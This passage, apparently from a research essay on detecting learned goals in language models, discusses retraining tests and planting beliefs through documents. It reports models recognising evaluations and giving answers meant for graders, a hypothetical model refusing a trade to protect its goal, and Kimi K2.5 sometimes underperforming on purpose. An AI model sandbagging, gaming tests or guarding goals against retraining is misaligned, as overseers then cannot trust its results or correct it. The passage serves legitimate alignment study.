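The two kinds of post should have equal cut scores during retraining. If influence lowers the score, training may remove the goal before anyone can observe it. Once designers have found such a goal, they can use this effect to remove it. Carlsmith suggests offering the coin-collecting model a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and then training against that choice.

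He expects this to work less well once a model understands its situation, because it might refuse the trade to protect its goal. Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. This is partly why the researchers changed beliefs through documents instead of prompts.

Training on documents can also have unintended effects. When the researchers tried to teach the model Kimi K2.5 that it would lose knowledge if it scored too well on a benchmark, it sometimes concluded that this had already happened and did badly on purpose. If both copies' choices follow the supposed influence, that would be fairly strong evidence of a learned goal. If the choices stay the same, the model may have no such goal, or it may have disbelieved the documents or recognised the test.
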